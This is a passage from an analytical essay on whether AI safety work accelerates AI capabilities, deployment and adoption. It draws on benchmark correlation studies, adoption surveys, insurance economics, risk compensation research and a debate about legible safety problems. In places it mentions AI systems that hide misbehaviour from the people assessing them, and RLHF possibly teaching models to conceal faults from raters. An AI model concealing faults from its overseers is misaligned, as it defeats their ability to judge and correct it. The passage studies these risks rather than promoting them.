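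One talented researcher also contributes a larger share of the progress when only a few dozen people train large language models than when thousands do. This is a better argument than compounding for the importance of early work. It is consistent with Christiano's guess that he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten.

### Attempts to measure the overlap

Experiments can partly answer whether safety research improves capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to report how their methods affect both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher with a new way to detect unusual inputs would measure how much detection improves and whether the system also classifies ordinary images more accurately. If only detection improves, the method has made the system safer without making it more capable. If accuracy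 rises too, the effect on overall safety is less clear, because a more capable system can also do more damage.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, preferably without advancing capabilities at all. Christiano objected to judging projects by a ratio. He would rather have ten units of safety and one of capabilities than one unit of safety and none of capabilities, even though the second has a perfect ratio. He would be right unless a unit of capability progress does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. His own C of 10 is just above that threshold, but it compares months of progress in each field, and he meant units that take similar labour to produce. A month of progress takes far more labour in capabilities than in safety, so the same labour advances capabilities by much less time.

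Two years later, in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from capability. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the results on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models, and they used it as a single capability score. Among the examples they list, the score ranges from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for a large one.

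Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They called anything below 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

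| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used to study the supervision of stronger AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
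| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right (calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly and positively with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing. Scores on some other benchmarks fell as capability rose, because the more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

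How closely a safety property appears to track general ability can depend on how it is measured. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time, with 60 percent confidence in each answer, and another is right 95 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence in each. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a much better Brier score, a common measure of forecasts that also penalises uncertainty. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

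These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for how much the models knew, it found no detectable link between any of the three benchmarks with enough data and how well the models completed ordinary agent tasks. This suggests less overlap than in the older conversational benchmarks, though a sample this small could easily hide a moderate link. Small samples can also produce misleading patterns. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to have a strong negative correlation across seven models, but it vanished with 18.

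It also found that a model that labelled everything "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on one benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that benchmarks for the same capability generally ranked models alike, but rankings from different benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had little or no relation to one another. Each of these properties may have several aspects that no single test covers. A low correlation with capability can mean either that a benchmark measures safety separately or that it measures nothing consistently.

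Opinions still differ on whether more capable models are safer. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers the intuition that they are better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several teams have reported the opposite for agents, with more capable models being easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It calls this evidence preliminary and did not check it independently. It also classes 24 of the 40 agent behaviour benchmarks it reviewed as measuring only safety, so most lack the joint reporting of safety and capabilities that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for.

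### Why a correlation is not a speed-up

The correlations between safety and capability scores in *Safetywashing* do not show that safety research speeds up AI development. Today's cars are both faster and safer in a crash than those of 1970, but this does not show that the engineers who designed crumple zones made cars faster. *Safetywashing* compares finished models of very different sizes, and the larger ones do better on many tests at once. MT-Bench scores have a correlation of 79.8 percent with the amount of computing power used in training, slightly higher than their correlation with the capability score, so scale alone could raise both scores.

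Measuring how a safety technique affects capability requires comparing the same model with and without it. The InstructGPT experiment did this for RLHF and found that people preferred the RLHF model's answers, but its scores on several standard tests fell. Across different models, those whose answers people prefer also tend to be more capable. This is compatible with the InstructGPT result because it compares models overall and doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

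A high correlation may even mean that safety work on a problem does not speed anything up. If each larger model is more truthful anyway, a year of work on truthfulness may add little to safety or capability beyond what the next model would have brought. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist as models grow.

A low correlation does not rule out a speed-up either. Resistance to prompts that get around a model's safeguards fell slightly as capability rose, so research on it looks like pure safety work by this measure. But a company that fears a scandal may hold back a model until it resists such prompts, in which case better resistance brings the release forward. The capability score only measures what a model can do, not effects on deployment or adoption. Estimating a counterfactual speed-up from any of these benchmarks would require knowing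 how much the technique changed a given model, how soon others would have found something as good, and how the improved model affected later investment. Christiano and Habryka had only guesses about the last two.

### When AI does the research

Automation could change all of these estimates, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research. Safety research may gain less from automation because its results are harder to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI systems that try to hide their misbehaviour, which can make a safety method look successful when it has failed.

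*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that capability researchers have to show that a system can do something, which they can usually judge by its average performance, while safety researchers have to show that it will not do something, even when an attacker or the system itself is trying to make it happen. Safety researchers therefore learn more from the 0.1 percent of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9 percent. An automated researcher can try thousands of ideas in a day if each one gets a quick and reliable score, so automation gives an advantage to the field whose ideas can be scored more quickly and reliably.

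Suppose the next generation of AI needs ten months of capability work and ten months of safety work. If automation makes capability work five times as fast and safety work twice as fast, the system is ready after two months and the safety work after five, so a three-month gap opens even though both have sped up. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts a similar gap, with most areas of capability research becoming ten times as fast before safety research does. Its author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly.

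Some safety problems have good measures of progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress by automated researchers on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can detect. The result may not carry over to open-ended problems. The experiment checked for lost capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may have weakened other capabilities.

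*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes ways to find out whether AI helps safety or capability research more. Companies could compare how well AI performs on research tasks from each field, or run randomised trials in which people do such tasks with and without AI. An easier option is to ask safety teams and the teams that train new models how much faster AI makes their work, though people may misjudge their own productivity. Most existing tests of AI research cover software engineering, so comparing AI's performance in the two fields would first require better tests for safety work.

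Automation could also increase B, the side effect of safety work on capabilities. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that the weaknesses that hold back AI systems in alignment research also hold them back in capability research. Improving an AI researcher's careful reasoning so that it can work on alignment also makes it better at designing stronger models. If a lack of control limits the use of automated researchers, as *From AGI to ASI* suggests, a safety technique that removes this limit could speed up capabilities more than ordinary capability work would. With A at 9 percent and C at 10, the harm would exceed the benefit once B passed about 110 percent.

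## How safety affects buyers, insurers and regulators

Safety work can speed up adoption without making a system more capable, just as better brakes can win over drivers who thought a car was dangerous. The size of this effect depends on how many potential buyers stay away because they fear failures rather than for other reasons.

### The buyer's calculation

A buyer who cares only about average costs adopts a system when:

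benefit > price + (number of uses × failure rate × loss per failure)

The part in brackets is the expected loss. Suppose a law firm is considering an AI tool that checks contracts and would save £50,000 of staff time a year. A licence costs £20,000. The firm handles 1,000 contracts a year, and the tool misses a serious problem in 0.8 percent of them, or 8 contracts. Each miss costs the firm £5,000, so the expected loss is £40,000. That brings the full cost to £60,000, which is more than the tool saves, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the developer halves the failure rate, the expected loss falls to £20,000 and the full cost to £40,000, which is less than the tool saves, so the firm buys it.

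A bakery that signs ten contracts a year might save £500 with the same tool. Halving the failure rate cuts its expected loss from £400 to £200, but the licence alone costs forty times the £500 saving, so even a perfect tool would be a bad purchase. A bank that pays its lawyers more might save £100,000 on 1,000 contracts, and would buy the tool at either failure rate.

Among firms with 1,000 contracts, only those whose benefit exceeds the price by between £20,000 and £40,000 will decide to buy because of the improvement. If few firms are in that range, even a large gain in safety hardly changes adoption. The extra testing may also raise the price. If it adds £15,000 to the licence, the law firm's full cost is £55,000 and it still refuses to buy.

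### Medical scanners after the radiation accidents

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into detailed pictures of the inside of the body. A chest scan delivers about 350 times the radiation of an ordinary chest X-ray. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that a medical centre in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose, because staff had set a scanner wrongly the year before. The *New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. In a 2010 survey, 25 percent of patients believed that CT scans raise the lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 3 percent in an earlier survey.

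Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used the scare to study how fear affects a market. The FDA found that the scanners had met its rules, so the sudden change was in people's beliefs about them. Galasso and Luo compared eight patent categories for radiation safety with 132 categories for other features of the same kinds of device. Based on the trend in the other categories, they would have expected 1.63 patent applications a year in each safety category after 2010. The actual number was about 1.78 higher, an increase of about 110 percent.

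Manufacturers may have moved engineers from other features to safety, which would exaggerate this figure. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the analysis using other medical devices, such as ultrasound machines and implants, as the comparison group, and still found increases of 36 to 87 percent. Manufacturers also submitted about 30 percent more new radiation devices to the FDA, relative to other devices. This estimate is less certain, but the increase came mainly from products whose summaries mentioned radiation dose.

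Some of the new features were simple, such as a display of the dose and a warning when it was too high. Another was iterative reconstruction, a method that can cut the radiation by up to 90 percent by starting with a guess at the picture and correcting it repeatedly. Engineers had known the method since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes per slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even after 2010 it was slower, and its pictures looked so artificially smooth that radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Doctors had mainly asked manufacturers for sharper pictures before the accidents, but afterwards they were willing to give up some speed and quality for a lower dose.

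The scare reduced the use of scanners but increased their sales. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, the number of high-radiation scans fell by about 20 percent relative to other imaging and had not recovered by 2017. Hospitals and clinics became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. The largest manufacturers responded most strongly and gained market share. They included General Electric, which had made the scanners in the first reported accidents.

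The FDA also reacted, taking longer to approve radiation devices, and the manufacturers' association turned the agency's suggestions for warnings and dose displays into industry standards. But the FDA had not asked for iterative reconstruction, so Galasso and Luo attribute investment in it mainly to hospital demand.

The study gives good evidence that frightened buyers pay for safety, but much weaker evidence that safety increases the use of a technology. The number of scans might have fallen further without the new equipment, but Galasso and Luo could not observe a market in which the scare happened and manufacturers did not respond.

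In their theoretical model, fear creates more investment in safe products than it destroys in risky ones when existing products are much less safe than they could be. If products are already about as safe as science allows, fear mostly shrinks the market. InstructGPT's low-cost gains in accuracy showed that language models still had plenty of room for improvement in 2022.

### What safety added to the cost of nuclear plants

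Safety can raise the price of a technology, as it does in nuclear power. An electricity company that buys a reactor pays for its protective structures, but much of the benefit goes to people who live nearby. The company therefore has less reason to buy extra safety than a hospital that worries about its own patients and legal liability.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined why American plants became so expensive. Across 107 plants, costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, although industry forecasts usually assume that costs fall with experience. To find the causes, they studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Their model adds up the cost of each material, which in simplified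 form is:

cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)

Suppose a cubic metre of concrete costs $100, and a worker who earns $50 an hour can place half a cubic metre an hour. Labour adds $100, bringing the total to $200. If inspections halve the worker's pace, labour costs $200 and the total rises to $300 for the same design.

Eash-Gates and colleagues used the full model with figures for 1976, 1987 and 2017 to calculate how much each variable had added to the cost, and then assigned these changes to broader causes. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and roughly another 30 percent to research and development, including a redesign that made the steel shell five times as thick. They attributed the remaining 40 percent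 or so to other declines in productivity, such as those caused by low morale and missing tools.

The 30 percent figure covers only the most direct effect of safety requirements on one part of the plant, the containment building, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's in 1976 and 1987. It leaves out any less direct effects, though safety was one aim of the redesign and constant rule changes may have contributed to the low morale. Eash-Gates and colleagues also had to use judgement in assigning changes to causes, but they checked their choices against patents and journal articles.

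The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, places more of the blame on regulation. It cites the same study's finding that 72 percent of the increase in whole-plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. That figure does not measure how much of the increase regulation caused. A government database that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite does list new safety rules, repeated redesign and managers' preoccupation with inspections among the reasons. Regulation's share of the increase for a whole plant could well be above 30 percent, but the study doesn't include an estimate.

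A developer pays for an improvement to an AI model once and can copy it to every customer at almost no cost, but a rule that a person must check every output adds a cost with each use. Many companies already bear this cost by choice. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry responsible for AI, found that 67 percent of the firms that used AI reported significant human input or checking. A more reliable model could save them some of that work.

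### Why firms say they do not use AI

Most firms still do not use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used it between December 2025 and May 2026. Between November and February, the bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey, including why firms did not plan to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, a response rate of only around 10 percent. The results could be skewed if firms with an interest in AI were more likely to answer.

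North Carolina firms use AI at nearly the national rate. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that among those with no plans to use it in the next six months, 63 percent said it did not apply to their business, 22 percent mentioned privacy or security, and only 7 percent mentioned cost. Statistics Canada (2025) found an even wider gap between the share citing lack of need and the share citing safety concerns.

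The answers change when a survey covers only firms that have seriously considered AI. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry gives 2025 figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, for firms with at least ten employees that considered AI and decided against it. Of these firms, 70 percent lacked expertise, 54 percent were unsure of the legal consequences and 53 percent worried about data protection. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) describes the same three problems as the main barriers for European businesses, but the Eurostat figures support this only for firms that considered AI.

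| Survey | Firms that answered | Saw no need or use for AI | Had a concern related to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2025–26 (Smith) | No plans to use AI | 63% | 22% (privacy or security) |
| Canada, 2025 (Statistics Canada) | No plans to use AI | 78% | 8% (privacy and security) |
| United Kingdom, 2025 (DSIT) | Users and non-users | 71% | 22% (ethical concerns) |
| European Union (Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry) | Considered AI and rejected it | 21% in 2024 | 53% in 2025 (data protection) |

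Buyers' incentives explain much of this pattern. A law firm that could save £50,000 by using an AI tool has to know how often the tool fails, and is more likely to mention that risk if it decides not to buy. A bakery with ten contracts a year has no reason to find out. Safety improvements therefore mainly affect firms that already see a use for AI.

The North Carolina figures give a rough upper estimate of how much privacy and security concerns hold back AI adoption. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* says that 56 percent of the state's firms did not plan to use AI. If 22 percent of those had privacy or security concerns, they made up about 12 percent of all firms. If all of these firms adopted AI once their concerns were removed, the share using it would rise from 19 to about 31 percent. The real effect would probably be much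 smaller, since firms could give several reasons and many of the worried ones may also have had no use for AI. In Canada, where 67 percent of firms had no plans to use AI, the same calculation puts the worried firms at about 5 percent of all firms.

These estimates leave out firms that were undecided and firms that would use AI more if they trusted it. They also count a bakery and a bank equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI, but weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32 percent. An AI company may lose more revenue from one bank that stays away for fear of a data leak than from hundreds of uninterested bakeries.

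Accuracy is also a safety concern, and some surveys don't list it separately. When YouGov asked small British businesses that use software about the barriers to AI, 65 percent named reliability and accuracy, and 51 percent named data security and privacy. These concerns are about ordinary failures, such as wrong answers and leaked records. Research on keeping future systems under human control would do little to relieve them unless the same techniques also made today's products more reliable, as RLHF did.

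### What people say and what they buy

DSIT's research shows how hard it is to infer firms' behaviour from their stated concerns. Only 22 percent of the 3,500 firms in its survey cited ethical concerns, but 80 percent of those that did called them a significant barrier, a higher proportion than for any other problem. In longer interviews with 100 of the firms, these concerns included bias and job losses, which a more accurate product would not necessarily solve. Most of the firms interviewed said their doubts about trusting AI had not stopped or delayed its use. Firms that did not use AI expressed less trust in it, often because they did not understand how it would work in their business.

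Employees also decide for themselves whether to use AI. Jones (2026) reports in *Why your employees aren't using AI* that, in a Gallup survey, nearly half of the workers who did not use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. A company can therefore buy an AI tool that many of its staff avoid.

An experiment could test these explanations by offering similar firms the same AI tool at the same price and giving a randomly chosen half an independent report on its failure rate. If more firms in that half bought the tool, the report would have caused the difference. A second experiment could keep the report and vary the actual failure rate, to see whether buyers notice a safer product and keep using it. The surveys did neither, so they cannot show how many of those who refused AI would buy it if it were safer. Galasso and Luo's study is stronger in this respect because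 it recorded scans, patents and equipment upgrades, but it concerns a different technology.

### What insurance changes

The buyer's calculation holds only if the firm can survive an unlucky year. Suppose the contract tool causes no small losses but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a £2 million claim. The expected loss is £20,000 a year, so the law firm should still gain £10,000 a year on average. But it may refuse the tool because a single claim could bankrupt it. If an insurer covers the risk for £26,000 a year, the firm pays £46,000 for the tool and the insurance together, which is less than the £50,000 it saves. The firm would then buy the tool, even though the tool is no safer than before.

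An insurance exclusion can slow adoption even when the tool's failure rate has not changed. If the firm's liability policy stops covering losses caused by AI, the firm has to bear the £2 million risk itself, buy separate cover or give up the tool. Some firms may keep the tool without realising they have lost their cover.

Insurers have reason to worry about AI because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 of these law firms and collects £26 million a year in premiums. If the firms' tools fail independently, it can expect about ten claims a year, worth £20 million in total. But if all the firms use the same model, one faulty update could cause 1,000 claims at once, worth £2 billion. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer might not survive 1,000 simultaneous claims. It may therefore exclude such losses, limit the total it will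 pay or charge much more.

Safety work can help with both problems. Evidence of a lower failure rate justifies a lower premium, and tests for faults that many customers share make huge simultaneous losses less likely. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* says that insurers now consider such evidence when deciding what to cover, that some investors require it, and that purchasing departments are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade body for technology companies and helps to run the government's programme in this area, so it has an interest in this market growing.

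### The British bet on independent assurance

The British government wants more of this evidence to come from independent assessors. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents AI assurance as a way to show that systems are trustworthy. Its central claim, quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), is that assurance "can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". The government told Parliament in a statement, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), that a strong assurance market would help make the UK the most attractive place for businesses to adopt AI.

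techUK's *One year on* lists the four immediate steps in the plan. The government would bring together a consortium to set professional standards, describe the skills assessors need, work out what information developers should share with them, and create a fund for new assurance methods. A year later the consortium was at work under BCS, the professional body for computing.

The government's argument is plausible. A law firm can't easily test a contract tool on thousands of documents, and it has reason to doubt the developer's own figures. An assessor can run the tests once for many buyers. But the quoted claim gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. An Imperial College London paper that repeats the government's reasons for supporting assurance also cites a 2024 economic assessment of the assurance market by the consultancy Frontier Economics. Growth in that market would not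 show that assurance leads companies to buy AI, since they might pay for assurance to satisfy a regulator or to check tools they had already decided to use.

DSIT's own survey gives the policy mixed support. Unclear regulation was a barrier for 28 percent of all firms and 43 percent of those planning to adopt AI. Firms asked for clearer rules, industry standards and tried-and-tested examples, and independent assessors could help with all three. But assessors could do little for the 71 percent of firms that had not identified a use for AI, unless they produced examples that showed those firms a use.

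### Actual and perceived safety

Buyers act on what they believe the failure rate is, which may be wrong. Suppose the developer of the contract tool halves its failure rate from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, but the law firm never hears about it. The firm still refuses to buy the tool, while existing customers suffer half as many failures. Now suppose the developer leaves the tool unchanged but persuades the firm that the rate is 0.4 percent. The firm buys it expecting to gain £10,000 a year, but loses £10,000 a year on average. A real improvement and a change in belief can both raise adoption, but only the improvement makes each use less harmful.

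Making a tool safer does not guarantee less total harm, because people may use it more. If customers check 10,000 contracts with the original tool, it misses 80 serious problems. If the safer version attracts enough buyers to check 25,000, it misses 100, even though it misses half as many per contract.

Independent assurance brings perceived safety closer to actual safety only if unsafe products can fail the test. A certificate that every developer can obtain raises confidence in safe and unsafe products alike. A benchmark score that rises with every larger model has the same effect, which is why Ren and colleagues objected to companies presenting such scores as progress on safety.

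Perceptions of safety can also be too pessimistic. During the CT scare, medical physicists complained that few news articles mentioned that a typical chest scan gives about as much radiation as a year of natural radon gas in an average home. Some patients may have gone without useful scans. *Dose Exposure vs. Diagnostic Accuracy*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the average American's dose from X-ray procedures did fall, by 20 percent between 2006 and the following decade. The society credits efforts such as training in low-dose methods and campaigns against unnecessary exposure. Its comparison starts three years before the accidents came to light, so it cannot show how much of the drop was due to the scare.

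## How developers respond when a system is made safer

Customers may use a safer tool so much more that total harm rises. Developers can also respond to safety work, by releasing a system earlier or making it more powerful. Either response offsets some of the added safety, and in certain economic models it offsets all of it.

### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, who has written about the long-term risks of AI for many years, described one version of this worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government officials can see and understand it, and illegible if they overlook it because it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. He treats the distinction as sharp for simplicity, but accepts that it is a matter of degree.

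Dai's examples of legible problems include an AI that says it wants to wipe out humanity and one that helps terrorists build a biological weapon. He left examples of illegible problems out of the essay because readers would dismiss any they did not recognise as real. After many people asked, he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes dangers from how people and AI systems interact. A commenter on the original essay suggested gradual disempowerment as an example, in which people slowly lose their influence over the economy and government even though each AI system does what its owner wants. Some researchers find this danger obvious, while others think solving alignment would remove it.

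Dai's argument needs four premises:

1. Leaders hold back a system while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
2. Some dangerous problems are illegible, so leaders do not hold back a system because of them.
3. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Researchers need the time before deployment to deal with the illegible problems.

Suppose a powerful system is working in the laboratory by 2030. It has a legible problem that researchers would solve in 2034 and an illegible one that they would solve in 2033. The leaders wait only for a solution to the legible problem, so they release the system in 2034, with both problems solved. If extra researchers join the work on the legible problem and solve it in 2031, the leaders release the system that year, two years before anyone solves the illegible one.

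If someone instead persuades the leaders in 2030 that the illegible problem is real, they will wait until researchers have solved both problems. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that working on highly legible problems has little value or even does harm.

The same project can also change from helpful to harmful. While leaders are unaware of a problem, solving it does not make them deploy sooner. Once they are waiting for the solution, finding it hastens deployment, which is dangerous if other problems remain unnoticed. Dai wants researchers to change direction then, though they will be inclined to carry on because of their jobs and habits. He has a similar worry about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign against building superintelligence, which concentrates on the danger that a misaligned AI takes over. If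 someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no further reason to wait.

Another commenter worried less about lost time than about making the illegible problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. If RLHF teaches a model to hide its faults from the people who rate it, the remaining problems become harder to find.

### Would leaders really wait?

Several commenters rejected the first premise. One pointed out that alignment was still unsolved and that nobody in charge was moving to halt development. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected competing companies to deploy a system even if they saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A third observed that companies have rushed out software ever since they became able to fix it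 on their own servers after release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the commercial pressure behind these doubts. A company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while many of the people an unsafe model could harm are not its customers. Several leading developers have adopted voluntary safety measures, but there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run.

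The example works out differently if the leaders would release the system in 2030 regardless of its faults. Solving the legible problem in 2031 instead of 2034 then shortens the public's exposure to it from four years to one. It doesn't reduce the time available to solve the illegible problem before release, because the leaders would release the system in 2030 either way.

Dai answered that one can replace "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment", and the argument still works. This is right, but the argument may then apply to far fewer problems. Dai wrote the essay after noticing that he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that Carlsmith might improve the company's model spec, which describes how a model should behave. Anthropic would hardly delay a model over a mediocre spec, so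 a better one would make the model safer without speeding up its release.

The fourth premise is also open to doubt. Researchers often make faster progress on a problem once it is legible, because they can reproduce it in experiments and test solutions. Leaving it alone at that point could waste the best opportunity to solve it. Some of Dai's problems are philosophical, and one commenter asked whether they could wait until after AGI, as long as people could still correct the system. If so, deploying earlier would do little harm. But the commenter also noted that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the system, and public pressure could lead them to replace right answers with wrong ones.

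Dai anticipated a reply from Christiano and restated Christiano's defence of RLHF in his own terms. Christiano wanted to learn how to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge, which is a less legible problem than a chatbot that ignores its instructions. If researchers have to solve the legible problem before they can make progress on the less legible one, earlier deployment may be worth accepting. Dai would ask Christiano whether researchers could work more safely on other problems that are even less legible.

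The reply is only as strong as the claim that one problem depends on the other. Christiano found that debate needed much larger models than he had expected, but his experience gives that claim only limited support. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he also rejects the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

Dai was surprised that nobody seemed to have written the argument down before. One commenter said its core was in a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. As the commenter understood the talk, Shlegeris looks for problems that companies are not yet working on but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy very powerful systems, so that a solution is ready when they want it. On this account, many safety researchers already work on problems that company leaders don't see, but they disagree with Dai about which problems those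 are. They also expect leaders to notice more of these problems as AI becomes more capable and its failures more obvious. Dai is less hopeful that leaders will notice the philosophical ones.

### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists have studied a similar response in drivers for half a century. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, so it also makes driving fast less risky. If drivers speed up because they are wearing belts, they lose some of the safety that the belts provide. Using a system more dangerously because it has been made safer is called risk compensation.

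In the classic study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) examined the safety rules that the US government introduced for new cars in the 1960s. He found the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules came in, and concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it. This conclusion depends on his estimate, based on economic and other trends, of how many people would have died without the rules.

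*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) challenged Peltzman's analysis and cited other research in which seat belts and safer designs had greatly reduced deaths among car occupants. Later economists mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the protection from the devices seemed to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign that drivers compensated for the added safety.

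Seat-belt laws offered a cleaner test, because American states introduced them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. A 2023 reassessment linked laws that let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a belt to a 5 to 9 percent fall in deaths among people in cars. FORRT, which keeps a public record of attempts to repeat published research, lists the reassessment as a successful replication.

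Most of these studies used totals for whole states or countries, which can't show who bought the safer cars. If careful drivers buy them first, airbags will appear to prevent accidents that those drivers would have avoided anyway. Comparisons between AI companies could mislead in the same way if the most careful companies are the first to adopt a new safeguard.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) avoided this problem in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* by following 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these features, but neither feature had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

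This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study did not measure anyone's speed, and its sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Government engineers had estimated that early airbags would reduce the probability of injury by 20 percent. At that rate, even if every car had an airbag, they would prevent injury in only about three of 16 such accidents, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

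Racing drivers seem to compensate much more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers also gain more from driving slightly faster, which can win them a race but saves a commuter only a minute or two.

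Even among ordinary drivers, compensation may be easy to miss because it takes time for people to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, and for officials to raise speed limits. An old thought experiment suggests that drivers respond to danger at least sometimes. If the government banned seat belts and fitted every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest, people would surely drive more carefully.

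### A developer with no rivals

How an AI developer responds when its system is made safer depends on what it gains from making the system more capable or deploying it more widely. The economist Philip Trammell models this response for a single developer in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). In the model, people outside the company first do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys it, or both. The system either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or does no harm.

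The developer's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and *C* + *k* otherwise. Here *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe, as the developer sees it. Trammell measures *C* by its benefit to the developer, so one more unit of *C* always adds one unit to the payoff. Capability makes a catastrophe more likely and safety work makes it less likely:

probability of survival = e^(−C/S)

expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

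To find the best choice of *C*, take the derivative of the expected payoff and set it to zero:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

C = S − k

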